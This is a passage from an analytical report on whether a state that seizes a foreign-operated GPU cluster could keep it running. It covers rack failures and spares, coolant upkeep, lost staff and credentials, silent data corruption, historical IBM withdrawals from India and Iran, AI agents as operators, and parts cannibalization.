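Each switch tray contains two switch chips, for 18 in the rack. Each GPU has 18 NVLink ports, one for each chip, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). The 72 GPUs therefore have 1,296 connections, which run through four cartridges of copper cable at the back of the rack. A GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, nine times as much as through a GB300's 800-gigabit network card.

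The power shelves turn the building's alternating current into direct current at about 50 volts, and a thick metal bar called a busbar carries it to the trays. Each shelf has six power supplies and can deliver 33 kilowatts. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so four shelves can carry the load if the other four fail.

The GB300 rack has the same layout but needs more power. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* gives a maximum of 142 kilowatts, while Lenovo, which sells its own version, gives 135 kilowatts with peaks of 155. Four power shelves can't supply that much. The GB300 also cools its main network cards with liquid, while the GB200 used fans. According to Lenovo, about 118 kilowatts of the heat goes into the liquid and 18 into the air, so the hall still needs air conditioning.

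Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a second generation of the same design (Chu, Patel and Nishball, *Vera Rubin*, 2026). Its compute trays have no internal cables, which should make them quicker to assemble and repair. But the rack draws roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts. Its trays also presumably won't fit a GB300 rack, so a host with both generations would need two sets of spares.

### What each failure takes out

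| Part | Number per rack | What stops if one fails | What a technician swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 72 | One GPU at first, then all four in the tray during the swap | Compute tray |
| CPU | 36 | The two GPUs on its board, then all four in the tray | Compute tray |
| NVLink switch tray | 9 | A ninth of every GPU's NVLink capacity, or possibly the whole rack | Switch tray |
| Copper cable cartridge | 4 | NVLink connections to many trays | Cartridge |
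| Power supply | 48 | Nothing, while the others can carry the load | Power supply |
| Busbar | 1 | The rack | Busbar |
| Coolant manifold | 2 | The rack | Manifold |

The factory solders each CPU to a board that also carries two GPUs, and Lenovo says replacing the CPU means replacing the whole board. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* cover compute trays but not the boards inside them. A technician with one dead GPU would therefore normally swap the tray and send it away for repair, but the host of a seized cluster would have no official place to send it.

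NVIDIA (2025) lists even fewer parts that owners of its own GB200 systems can replace themselves: a power supply, the module that manages the power supplies, and a cache drive. For any other part, they have to contact Nvidia. Lenovo allows trained technicians to replace trays, cable cartridges, manifolds and busbars, so people outside Nvidia can do this work, and a host that kept its technicians could continue it.

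A failed switch tray removes two of each GPU's 18 connections. The hardware could in principle keep running on the other 16, but only if Nvidia's control software, which runs on the switch trays, can work without the failed tray. If it can't, a host without a spare switch tray would lose fast communication across all 72 GPUs. The GPUs could still exchange data through their network cards, which would be far too slow for some jobs but adequate for small models.

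Lenovo recommends keeping spare compute and switch trays equal to at least 2 percent of those in use. For Humain's planned 18,000 GPUs, that would be 90 compute trays and 45 switch trays. At the 3.3 percent ceiling derived from Meta's interruptions, about 594 GPUs would fail in the first year, mostly in different trays, and the spare compute trays would run out in about eight weeks. At Delta's 0.8 percent, the spares would last seven and a half months. Spares of 2 percent are enough for a customer whose vendor keeps sending back repaired trays, but a host would want several times that number.

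Operators can also leave part of each rack in reserve. The American AI company Reflection AI trained a model on GB300 racks in 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the main job used only 16 of the 18 compute trays in each rack, while the other two ran less important work until the main job needed them.

How long would that reserve last? Suppose GPUs fail at random and nobody repairs anything:

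| Yearly GPU failure rate | Racks with 16 fully working trays after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 98% | 78% |
| 3.3% | 61% | 4% |

Two-thirds of the trays would still have all four GPUs. If staff moved good trays between racks, they could fill about three-quarters of the racks to 16 trays, compared with 4 percent if they didn't. A host's ability to move trays would therefore matter more than the reserve.

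### Round the coolant loop

Two separate loops of liquid carry heat out of the building. In the inner loop, a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger, pushes coolant through hoses to a manifold, a vertical pipe at the back of each rack. Quick connectors link the manifold to each tray, where the coolant flows through fine channels in the cold plates, which are metal plates on top of the chips. The coolant then returns through a second manifold to the heat exchanger, where it passes its heat to the building's water in the outer loop. That water carries the heat to chillers or cooling towers outside.

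Warmer coolant has to flow faster. Lenovo specifies 59 liters a minute for a GB300 rack if the coolant arrives at 25°C, and 177 liters if it arrives at 45°C, the maximum. The reason is simple arithmetic:

heat removed = flow × heat capacity of the coolant × rise in temperature

Water removing 118 kilowatts of heat warms by about 29°C at a flow of 59 liters a minute and by about 10°C at 177 liters a minute. In both cases the coolant leaves the rack at about 54°C.

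In a cool climate, outdoor radiators can bring the water below 45°C for most of the year without a chiller. But they can't cool it below the temperature of the outside air, which can pass 45°C in Abu Dhabi in summer. A host there would need chillers or evaporative cooling on the hottest days. If some of that equipment broke down in August, the host could shut down some racks or, if the pumps could deliver the extra flow, run the coolant warmer.

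A complete loss of cooling would stop the racks within minutes. If we assume that each rack's share of the inner loop is 100 liters, the coolant would warm by about 17°C a minute once the heat exchanger stopped working. The equipment therefore has backups. The distribution unit in Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* can handle 250 kilowatts, about the heat that two GB300 racks put into their coolant, and staff can replace either of its two pumps while the unit runs.

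The slower problems come from chemistry and dirt. Yaroch and Miller, in *Guidelines for Using Propylene Glycol-Based Heat Transfer Fluids in Liquid Cooled Racks*, a working draft for the Open Compute Project, describe a common coolant called PG25. It is about a quarter propylene glycol, which keeps bacteria from growing, and the rest is water with chemicals that prevent corrosion. Yaroch works for Dow, which sells such coolants, but the advice is mostly ordinary water treatment:

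- **Water.** Calcium and magnesium leave scale on the cold plates, and chloride and sulfate corrode metal. Each should stay below 25 parts per million in the water used for cleaning and flushing. Water purified by reverse osmosis will probably meet this limit, and many desalination plants use the same process.
- **Corrosion inhibitors.** These can run low over time. Staff have to test the coolant and may need to add more, using only chemicals that suit the original mixture.
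- **Filters.** They catch particles down to 5 to 25 thousandths of a millimeter. A new system sheds metal debris and needs frequent filter changes, so a host that seized a new hall would need a stock of filters almost immediately.
- **Seals.** The wrong rubber can contaminate the coolant. Some cheaper seals contain sulfur and may slowly release sulfate, which then corrodes the metal.

Rau's *Four Factors to Consider When Selecting the Right Glycol-Based Fluid*, also written for Dow, recommends a full laboratory analysis at least once a year. A refinery or desalination plant already has people who can measure acidity, chloride and dissolved metals. But they would need the previous operator's records, because mixing unsuitable inhibitors can do more harm than leaving the coolant alone.

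There is little good evidence on how quickly neglect would ruin a rack. Alliance Chemical's *OAT vs NOAT vs HOAT Inhibitor Chemistry for Data Center Cooling* warns that the wrong inhibitor may go unnoticed until year two or three, when a cold plate leaks or a heat exchanger clogs. It also gives a six-year replacement interval for one long-lasting type of inhibitor. The company sells coolant and so has an incentive to exaggerate the risk, but two or three years is plausible for slow corrosion. Blocked channels would be noticeable earlier because the GPUs would run hotter and slow down to prevent damage.

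### Specialist parts and ordinary plant

Most of the cooling and power equipment is ordinary industrial hardware, and propylene glycol is a common chemical. Even for the racks' power supplies, Lenovo lists versions from two Taiwanese manufacturers, Delta and Lite-On.

The specialist items are the cold plates, the manifolds, the quick connectors and the tools for servicing them. A good machine shop could probably copy a manifold, but the fine channels in a cold plate are harder to make. The quick connectors follow an industry standard, so a host might find replacements outside Nvidia's suppliers. Each rack has 27 liquid-cooled trays with at least 54 connections to the manifolds, one in and one out per tray.

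Changing a tray is heavier work than changing a server part, but most of the equipment is simple. Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* requires a trained technician with a lift, fresh coolant, a pump, an air compressor, a nitrogen cylinder and a kit of special hoses and fittings. Only the kit would be difficult to buy locally, and a host could order extra kits while it was still a customer. According to Lenovo, the rack's manifolds let staff pull out a tray without draining the whole system.

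The building also needs enough spare capacity for maintenance. For its GB200 design, NVIDIA calls for a Tier 3 building, where staff can service any one pump, chiller or transformer without shutting down the computers. NVIDIA allows 1.2 megawatts for each 576-GPU unit, so Humain's 18,000 GPUs would need about 37 megawatts.

If the building's water loop failed permanently, the host could switch to units that blow the coolant's heat into the room. Supermicro sells them in 180- and 240-kilowatt versions, and Meta uses similar equipment in older halls designed for air cooling. Meta's version of the NVL72 spreads the 72 GPUs over two racks, each of which can draw up to 93.5 kilowatts (Arnold and Bowman, *Meta’s Catalina Platform (NVL72)*, 2025). With these units, the hall's air conditioning has to remove all the heat, so in Abu Dhabi they would probably work for only part of a large cluster.

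### Leaks

Leaking coolant can damage electronics and cause short circuits, so the racks have leak sensors. Meta places them near the cold plates, at the bottom of each tray, in the manifold area and on the floor. According to Arnold and Bowman, the response depends on the size of the leak. After a small one, the system reports the problem and staff swap the tray at a convenient time. If a tray has a larger leak, it goes into standby, its coolant supply shuts off, and staff replace it. After a leak at rack level, the rack loses power and coolant and may have to go back to the supplier.

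The first GB200 racks leaked before they reached customers. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 AI server cabinets* cites a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN that linked the leaks to manifolds, quick connectors and hoses. Nvidia's suppliers also had to fix overheating, software bugs and faulty connections between chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*. Shipments began at the end of the first quarter of 2025.

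No operator appears to have published how often GB200 or GB300 racks leak in use. Reflection AI's account of its main failures doesn't mention leaks, which is mildly reassuring, but its cloud provider may have dealt with some before they affected the job. The worst case for a host would be a hidden defect like the one in Titan's resistors, such as a batch of hoses or connectors that began to leak years after installation.

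### From unstable racks to a finished training run

According to *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks as of August 2025. The copper cabling was still unreliable after long stress tests, and operators complained that the tools for finding faults in it were poor. NVIDIA (2026) lists five releases of the rack's firmware and software between June 2025 and January 2026. A cluster cut off early from vendor updates would have missed most of them.

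Reflection AI's 2026 run is the most detailed public record of what came next. It used 6,144 GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days, of which 1.7 went to other work on the cluster. The job had to recover 103 times, or about five times a day:

6,144 GPUs × 20.2 days ÷ 103 ≈ 1,205 GPU-days, or 3.3 GPU-years per interruption

Meta had one interruption per 9.5 GPU-years. The rack design may explain only part of the gap, because Reflection AI's total includes software faults such as expired login credentials, and Meta has much more experience with huge jobs. However, Reflection AI found that the number of interruptions depended more on which cluster it used than on its own training software.

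NVLink faults came mostly from failed switch chips. That fits the complaints about the racks, but eight-GPU servers have NVLink trouble too. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that NVLink errors were the most common hardware fault on the *Solar Open* team's 504 B200s, which were in such servers. Other failures came from power problems rather than the GPUs or cooling. Several power failures stopped Reflection AI's entire cluster. Power faults also caused most sudden crashes of individual trays, but the provider fixed those faults quickly.

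A restart took a median of 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step. The job then needed a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90 percent of its normal speed, and in 19 cases it crashed again before it had fully recovered. At the same failure rate, a 65,000-GPU job at Stargate UAE would stop every 27 minutes. It would spend most of its time recovering unless the host had software that kept the healthy racks training.

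Reflection AI increased the share of time spent on training steps that counted toward the finished model without replacing the hardware. The share was 73.2 percent for most of the run and 92.3 percent in the last 3.4 days. The team had adjusted its alarms, changed how often it saved checkpoints and improved its detection of faulty hardware.

The company then used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. It recorded 99 failures, and the job recovered automatically from 89. That works out to one failure per 8.1 GPU-years, close to Meta's rate, but Reflection AI says the record doesn't measure how often failures happened. About 80 percent of the GPUs were running the model rather than updating it, and a failure in one of these usually didn't stop the rest. One large fault took down several racks at once, and the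 job lost about 7 percent of a batch of work.

Reflection AI's staff restarted faulty machines, switched their power off and on, or handed them to the vendor, but the report doesn't give the number for each, so it's unclear how many trays were beyond local repair. Nobody seems to have published permanent failure rates for GB300 switch trays or cable cartridges.

### Compared with air-cooled servers

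An isolated host would find air-cooled eight-GPU servers easier to keep running. Each server has its own fans, power supplies and NVLink switches, so most faults affect no more than eight GPUs. Nvidia also documents more repairs for these servers. The *DGX B200 Service Manual* includes instructions for replacing fans, drives and network cards and for removing the motherboard tray, and the *DGX H100/H200 Service Manual* also covers replacing memory modules. A technician can do all of this without nitrogen or coolant.

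The racks do have two advantages. A dead GPU disables a tray of four GPUs instead of a server of eight. If 3.3 percent of GPUs failed each year and none were repaired, two-thirds of the trays would be fully working after three years, compared with only 45 percent of the servers. Liquid also keeps the chips cooler, and Titan's record suggests that this may slow their aging.

For large training runs, the threefold difference between Reflection AI's and Meta's interruption rates is the best available measure of how much harder the racks are to run, although it probably overstates the effect of the design. The difference should be much smaller for inference, because a rack with several failed trays can still hold many eight-GPU groups. The gap in lifespan depends mostly on maintenance. With clean coolant and plenty of spare switch trays and cartridges, the racks might last about as long as the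 servers, since GPU failures would limit both. If the host neglected the coolant, the racks could start failing after two or three years while air-cooled servers kept working.

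## Operating the cluster after foreign engineers leave

Clean coolant and spare trays are useless without people who know how to handle them. Unlike a parts shortage, which gets worse every year, a staff shortage is worst at the start, because the remaining staff learn as they go. Microsoft's team, working on processors that were new to everyone, took a few months to cut its average repair time from 116 hours to 12. For a host, the difficulty of those months would depend mostly on which people left and whether it still had the passwords and records.

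### The hardest jobs to fill

The table ranks a cluster's jobs roughly from easiest to hardest to fill. The easiest involve work that every Gulf city already needs, while the hardest require skills that only a few companies in the world have ever needed. The order is a judgment based on the kinds of faults that large clusters have, since nobody seems to have measured it.

| Staff | What they do | Where a Gulf host could find replacements |
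|---|---|---|
| Cooling and power engineers | Run pumps, chillers and transformers, and test the coolant | Refineries, desalination plants and utilities |
| Technicians | Swap trays, drives, cables and transceivers | Local recruits, after weeks or months of training |
| Network engineers | Configure switches and find bad links | Telephone companies for Ethernet, but few places for InfiniBand |
| Cluster software engineers | Run the job scheduler, the storage and the drivers | Universities and oil companies' computing centers, after months of learning the site |
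| Performance specialists | Find slow or miscalculating GPUs and tune training runs | A small number of AI companies, mostly abroad |
| Vendor field engineers | Diagnose undocumented faults and get them fixed | Nowhere outside the vendor |

A site needs many technicians but only a few performance specialists, so a host might keep large training runs going by persuading those specialists to stay, but they would also have the best offers elsewhere. When Nvidia left Russia in 2022, it invited its staff there to work in other countries, and it could do the same for engineers in Abu Dhabi.

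The vendor's field engineers come last because much of their value comes from the people they can call. After two years on site, a local engineer might know the GB300 just as well, but couldn't ask the firmware's developers what an undocumented error code means or get them to fix the bug behind it. The host would have to work around such faults, usually by keeping the affected machine out of large jobs.

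### Passwords, keys and records

A host that took the building by force might not be able to log in to anything inside it. Passwords protect the servers, their management controllers, the switches and the storage. Large operators often check those passwords against a central login system, which could be in another country. With physical access, the host could usually erase a server and set it up again, but doing this for thousands of servers could take weeks.

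Erasing a machine also erases its configuration. A big cluster has tens of thousands of network addresses and cables, and its operators have to know where each cable goes. A host that lost the route tables for an Ethernet fabric with fixed routes, like OpenAI's, would have to work them out again from the cabling.

Encryption could do more lasting damage. Operators commonly encrypt stored data, and if the keys are on a server abroad, the host can reuse the drives but can't read the data on them. It would lose the training data, the checkpoints and any models the tenant stored, which might be worth far more than the drives. It could still run open-weight models, so the loss would harm inference much less than it would harm a half-finished training run.

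Companies often keep runbooks (written instructions for dealing with known faults) and monitoring records (what each machine has done in the past) in online services that the head office can close in minutes. Both are small enough to copy easily. The operators of a 504-GPU cluster in South Korea collected about 126 gigabytes of measurements in 55 days. At the same rate per GPU, 65,000 GPUs would produce about 16 terabytes in that time, which fits on a few drives. Whether the host got the runbooks and records would therefore depend on where the operator had stored them.

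Keeping the cluster running is much easier for the host if a local company already operates the site. If G42's own staff ran Stargate UAE, they would already have the passwords and cable maps, and the cluster might lose only a few days of work. Under the plans Amazon announced with Humain, by contrast, a foreign cloud company would help manage the machines, and local employees might only replace parts. A cloud company uses its own software to assign machines to customers and check what each customer may do, and that software may need servers in other countries. A host that seized such a site would have to rebuild the management layer from open-source tools, which could easily take months.

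American companies operate a large share of the big data centers in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of these projects, which made up 48 percent of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, they operated 27 percent of the projects and 56 percent by investment value. The figures are rough, partly because the researchers couldn't identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals.

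Richardson and colleagues see American operators as a way for Washington to control hardware that has already left the country. Export controls can only stop future shipments, but Washington could halt work at an existing site by ordering its American operator to stop. The host might therefore lose its operator before it had decided to seize the cluster.

### Five organizations for 504 GPUs

Even the small Korean cluster where the *Solar Open* team trained its model used many kinds of expertise. *From Detection to Recovery* describes 63 servers, 60 for training and three spares, run jointly by five organizations. SK Telecom operated the cloud, Upstage developed the model, Lablup provided the management software, Nvidia's Korean office looked after the hardware, and VAST Data supplied the storage.

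The team needed all that expertise for one early fault. When they first started training on 60 servers, loading the data took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes. Tests on two to four servers had gone well, and even at full scale each server's traffic looked ordinary. The training program was supposed to read the data in large continuous blocks, but the storage system was receiving many small, scattered requests. Sixty servers sending these at once overwhelmed the part of the system that tracks where files are.

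The team found the cause of the slow start-up by putting readings from the training program, scheduler, network and storage on a single timeline, because no single company's measurements showed it. They then split the data files among the GPUs and changed how the storage system deleted files and read ahead, which cut start-up time to less than eight minutes.

A host that seized a cluster already working at full size would inherit the solutions to problems like this one. It would face new problems when it made changes, such as training a different model or adding a hall. Its engineers could probably learn to split data files without help, but they would find it harder to modify a storage system without its maker's support.

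Some of the most useful knowledge at the Korean site was about individual machines. Over 73 days and 224 training sessions, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which servers were left out of a large job. Many of these exclusions were deliberate. When operators suspected that a server was slow, they gave it a small job so that the scheduler would leave it out of the large one. They had no record of how fast each training step ran, so they noticed slow servers only by comparing sessions.

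A new crew could undo this without realizing it. Such a server would look healthy to them and wasted on a trivial job, so putting it back into the main training run would seem like the obvious step. That run would then slow to the bad server's pace, probably without triggering an alarm.

Error codes only partly substitute for such experience. Of 21 server failures that the team studied, only 10 produced a code that showed which machine had failed and when. The team also looked for early warnings in 751 types of measurement and found none that worked for every type of failure. One GPU replaced 254 faulty rows of its memory over 55 days, at an increasing rate. Nvidia says operators can ignore the errors that lead to such repairs, because the hardware corrects them. The GPU never reported a serious fault before it disappeared from the system and staff had to replace it. An engineer who had seen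 a hundred such GPUs might have recognized the pattern in time.

### Restarting without anyone awake

Automatic restarts could cover for some missing staff, especially at night. The Korean cluster's software waited about ten minutes after a failure and tried again. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that 4 of 12 series of automatic attempts (33 percent) restarted training, compared with 13 of 104 manual starts (12.5 percent).

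The comparison overstates how well the software did, because a series could include many attempts, while a manual start was only one. The 12 series contained 61 retries. If each successful series had one retry that worked, the success rate was about 7 percent per retry, which is lower than the manual rate. In one case the software failed 30 times in a row because a restart couldn't fix the fault.

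When automatic restarts worked, they shortened the median wait before training resumed to 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for manual recoveries. The exact gap means little because there were only four automatic recoveries to measure. Some manual recoveries took up to 53 hours because no one was available to deal with failures at night or on weekends. A host that had lost half its engineers would have many more of these long delays.

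Two of the slow automatic recoveries took 9.65 and 3.25 hours because staff had replaced some hardware without renewing the GPU licences that went with it. The repaired servers couldn't rejoin the cluster, which left too few for a 60-server job, so every restart failed. The operators later switched to licences that could move between machines. A host whose management software is licensed to particular hardware could repair a server and still be unable to use it.

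The experts also failed often. Even with five organizations involved, including Nvidia, seven out of eight manual starts never reached training. The host's engineers could match that record without being perfect, but they would have to keep trying.

### GPUs that give wrong answers

The hardest fault to diagnose is silent data corruption, in which a GPU miscalculates without reporting an error. In one Meta job, it caused many of the 37 interruptions that engineers spent hours or days tracing to seven servers. Automation handled most of the job's other faults.

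Salpekar and colleagues describe one of these searches. In a model with about 2 trillion weights, 32 neighboring weights suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which server had been calculating that part of the model, then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

Meta later built a more systematic test for faulty servers. Two runs of the same training job normally give slightly different results, because some software shortcuts change the order of the arithmetic. Meta's test turns those shortcuts off and trains on the same data repeatedly. A healthy server then produces an identical checkpoint every time, so a server whose checkpoint differs is faulty. A host could build a similar test with its frozen software if it had a good engineer and some months to spare.

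At Meta's rate, a 10,000-GPU job would have one of these interruptions about every six days. That is tolerable if the staff can find the bad server. Otherwise, the job will keep being assigned the same server and failing or producing errors, and the staff may have to discard days of training because they don't know when the errors began. Inference is less affected because a bad GPU changes only the answers from its own group. The operators can look for it by giving every group the same question with random variation turned off and comparing the answers.

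Experts can leave behind software that does part of their work. When a job hangs, the Meta tool that detects slow GPUs can also find the GPU that the others are waiting for. Meta's engineers tested it on about 1,500 deliberate faults. It identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the remaining cases. But the tool relies on detailed data from Meta's own version of the communication library, so a host couldn't simply copy it.

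### IBM's customers in India and Iran

India replaced a computer maker's entire maintenance staff when IBM left in 1978, after the government required foreign companies to hand majority ownership of their Indian businesses to Indians. The state-owned Computer Maintenance Corporation (CMC) took over the work. *Computer Maintenance Corporation* (Parliament of India, 1985) records a minister's answer that CMC served all of IBM's users, whatever the type, age, size or location of their machines.

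Mohan recalls in *IBM 1401 Series in India* that Indian Railways kept many of its 1401s running until 1989, 11 years after IBM left and 30 years after it launched the model. Mohan, who seems to have been one of the maintenance engineers, says the target was to keep each machine available more than 98 percent of the time. A state company designed a new processor for the 1401 from standard chips, with more memory and almost three times the speed, but customers upgraded no more than half a dozen machines because small modern computers had become a better buy.

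Official figures are consistent with his account but don't prove it. India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India (1991), counts 70 IBM systems under CMC's care in 1984–85 and 33 in 1990–91. Some of the later ones may have been new, since CMC got approval to import an IBM computer in 1985. Dataquest's *1976-1985* gives a starting figure of 800 IBM installations, but that probably includes simpler punched-card equipment, so these figures don't show that CMC lost nine-tenths of the machines in six years.

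CMC had advantages that a host might not get. It offered its services to IBM's customers in November 1977, seven months before IBM stopped. IBM agreed to sell CMC all the spare parts and tools in the country for 38 million rupees, and Tech Monitor reports that CMC also took over IBM's premises and staff. So IBM's former staff may have kept repairing the same machines.

India still depended on foreign parts. In 1989–90, 89 percent of the spares CMC used, across all makes of computer, came from abroad, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India. The ministry replied that Indian firms had learned to make many of the mechanical parts. CMC also kept sending engineers overseas for training, usually 30 to 90 a year. India's experience is therefore good evidence that local staff can replace the manufacturer's, but only when parts and knowledge keep coming from abroad.

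CMC also struggled to keep those staff. Over five years, 414 of its technical employees left, more than half of its average technical workforce of 756. About 70 percent of everyone who left the company had been there less than three years. CMC's managers said the rest of the industry lost people faster, but they gave the auditors no data. Engineers who can run a 65,000-GPU cluster would be in at least as much demand, and unless the host kept them from leaving, it would have to keep training new ones.

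Iran is a closer match politically, but the evidence is thin. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Computers in Persia* counts more than 600 computers in Iran in 1977, including thirty IBM System/370 mainframes, and says that users mostly leased them. Computer use declined after the 1979 revolution, as foreign firms withdrew and the economy was in disorder, but later recovered. IBM's Iranian branch passed to the government in 1981. Khalilinejad (2025), in *Information Technology in Iran*, lists internal support offices for maintaining IBM and NCR systems after the revolution. No reliable source seems to record how long the thirty mainframes lasted, so we can't use Iran to estimate how many years a cluster could run.

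The way foreign operators left Iran is better documented. EDS, an American company, was computerizing the social security system. Luce's *Events in the United States* (1981) records that EDS told the health ministry on December 4, 1978 that it was ending its contract and leaving the country. According to EDS (1981), ten of its people stayed in Tehran at first and about 20 returned the following week, partly to reassure the Iranian employees. On December 28, the authorities arrested two of its staff. A host should expect a similar few weeks of confusion, in which some engineers are still willing to explain things unless arrests frighten them away.

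### AI agents as operators

Unlike India and Iran, a host today could use AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, to help run the cluster. How much these agents could do at a cut-off site is uncertain and probably varies a lot from job to job.

Monitoring is the work a short-staffed host would most like to hand over to AI agents. At Meta's rate, a 10,000-GPU job stops about three times a day. If agents handled 79 percent of those stops, people would handle about four a week instead of twenty. This estimate is optimistic, since a monitoring task at OpenAI may differ from recovering from a hardware fault. But an agent that could read the error logs would at least be unlikely to try the same failed restart 30 times.

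Agents could also help adapt the frozen serving engine to new models. They would make mistakes, as AI models did when writing GPU kernels, but they could still be useful if the host had good tests, because a failed attempt does little harm if someone notices it.

The host would probably have to run its agents on open-weight models, which are usually weaker than the best closed ones. The gap should matter more for diagnosing an unfamiliar fault than for routine monitoring. The agents would improve with each new open-weight release, as long as the host's old drivers could run the new models.

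Agents would also need the site's runbooks and fault history. Without them, an agent could read faster than a newly hired engineer but would struggle just as much. The host would want to run its agents on a few GPUs separate from the main cluster, so that they would keep working if the cluster stopped.

AI agents would change the order of the jobs in the table. They could take over much of the cluster software engineers' routine work and some of the performance specialists' searching, but a person would still have to drain a tray and lift it out of the rack. An agent could guide an inexperienced technician through that job. The host would have more reason to hesitate before giving agents full administrator rights, because Nvidia would not replace hardware they disabled. A mistaken restart wastes half an hour, but the wrong firmware update could disable every switch tray in the building.

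## Taking parts from dead machines and repairing boards locally

Once the storeroom is empty, the only Nvidia parts left on the site are inside machines. A broken server usually has one or two dead parts and many good ones, so technicians can strip a few servers to fix the rest, which engineers call cannibalization. This can't repair a dead GPU, but it can keep that GPU from idling the seven healthy ones beside it. The dead GPU has to go to a repair workshop, and China has a small industry that fixes Nvidia chips without Nvidia's help.

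### Moving the failures into fewer machines

Suppose a host has 1,000 nodes, each with eight GPUs and eight network cards, and in one year it loses 5 percent of the GPUs and 2 percent of the network cards. Both rates are round numbers chosen for the example. If any dead part idles its whole node, a node survives the year only if all 16 parts do:

0.95⁸ × 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.564

Although 95 percent of the GPUs would still work, only about 564 nodes would, because the failures would be scattered over many machines. The 436 idle nodes would contain almost 3,100 healthy GPUs.

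If technicians can move any part to any node, they can gather the dead parts into a few nodes and make the rest whole. The number of whole machines then depends only on the scarcest part:

whole machines = working parts of the scarcest type ÷ number of that part in each machine

The 7,600 surviving GPUs are enough for 950 nodes, and the 7,840 surviving network cards are enough for 980. The host can therefore run 950 nodes, limited by the number of GPUs.

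The other 50 nodes also supply spares of nearly everything else, including processors, drives, fans and power supplies. The host shouldn't need to buy many of these parts as long as GPUs fail faster than they do.

Mathematicians developed the theory of cannibalizing machines for parts long before GPUs existed. Simon (1972), in *The reliability of multicomponent systems subject to cannibalization*, describes an earlier model by Hirsch, Meisner and Boll in which maintainers who have no spare take a working part from wherever its loss does the least harm. In a cluster, that is usually a node that is already broken. Simon's model allows for limits on which parts can be moved, and those limits matter a great deal for GPUs.

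### Boards, trays and single GPUs

When one GPU dies, a site technician may have to replace the whole eight-GPU board. About 663 of the 1,000 boards in the example would still have all eight GPUs working after a year. Network cards are easy to swap and there are enough for 980 nodes, so the number of working boards would limit the host to about 663 nodes. Cannibalization would then save only 99 nodes, compared with 386 if GPUs could be moved one at a time.

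The difference grows every year. This table gives the share of machines that a host could keep whole if 5 percent of GPUs failed each year and other parts were plentiful:

| Smallest piece that technicians can move | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| Two-GPU board | 90% | 74% | 60% |
| Four-GPU tray | 81% | 54% | 36% |
| Eight-GPU board | 66% | 29% | 13% |

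In H100 and B200 servers, each GPU sits on its own module, which plugs into the shared board. A well-equipped workshop may therefore be able to move a single GPU, even if the vendor normally exchanges the whole board. In a GB300 tray, two GPUs and a CPU share one board, so the most a workshop could easily do is move the whole board.

Military aircraft differ in the same way. *A Model to Study* (Hoover, Jondrow and colleagues, 2002) cites an estimate that about 25 percent of the parts in an F-16 fighter are hard to cannibalize, while the A-10, a simpler attack aircraft, has only about ten such parts. *Estimating Aircraft Recoverable Spares Requirements with Cannibalization of Designated Items* (Gaver, Isaacson and Abell, 1993) reports that when the US Air Force bought spares for wartime, it identified the parts that were relatively easy to cannibalize and assumed that maintainers would concentrate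 shortages of those parts in as few aircraft as possible. The study found that planning peacetime stocks this way would save money too. A host that was still a customer could do something similar by spending its spares budget on parts that technicians can't move between machines and relying on stripped machines for the rest.

The table also overstates the damage for many jobs, because it counts a server with seven live GPUs as a loss. After one year, about 279 of the 1,000 boards would have exactly one dead GPU. If the server still starts and its software can ignore the dead GPU, the other seven can work. Such a server could run a model that needs four GPUs and run smaller jobs on the other three. Boards with seven or eight live GPUs would hold about 96 percent of surviving GPUs, so a host that mainly wanted inference might cannibalize few boards in the early years.

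Large training runs are less flexible because engineers usually divide the work equally among servers with the same number of GPUs, and a seven-GPU server doesn't fit that layout. The host could keep intact servers for training and use the damaged ones for inference, which would delay the need for difficult repairs.

### What swapping costs

The best figures on the labor that cannibalization requires come from armed forces, which routinely take parts from one aircraft or ship to repair another. GAO's *Military Aircraft* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counts about 850,000 cannibalizations in the Air Force and Navy over five years, which took 5.3 million extra hours of work. GAO found in 2025 that Navy crews were still stripping grounded F/A-18 fighters for a radio cable that only one vendor could make. Officials had considered copying the cable or stocking up on it, but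 decided both would cost too much.

Cannibalizing an aircraft part takes at least twice as long as a normal repair. Besides replacing the broken part, the mechanic has to take a good part out of a donor aircraft and later install a new one there. A host would skip that last step, because no new part is coming and the donor machine will never run again.

A host that chose its donor machines permanently would avoid some of the worst waste. GAO describes a component of a jamming system that mechanics removed or installed 16 times in six days, on four aircraft. Four F/A-18s had lost so many parts that one of them needed an estimated $568,000 of work to put it back together. This waste comes largely from treating every aircraft as one that must fly again. The Air Force got better results at two bases by choosing the donor aircraft centrally and having a small team do all the swaps.

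The labor also looks manageable. In the example, technicians would raise the number of whole nodes from 663 to 950 by stripping the 50 boards with the most dead GPUs and moving about 290 GPUs. A 100,000-GPU site would need about 3,700 moves a year. The Air Force averaged 7.2 extra hours each time it cannibalized an aircraft part. If moving a GPU took twice that, the site would need about 25 full-time technicians. The comparison with aircraft is rough, and testing a GPU might take longer than swapping it, but labor would become a serious obstacle for a state only if this estimate were too low by a factor of ten or more.

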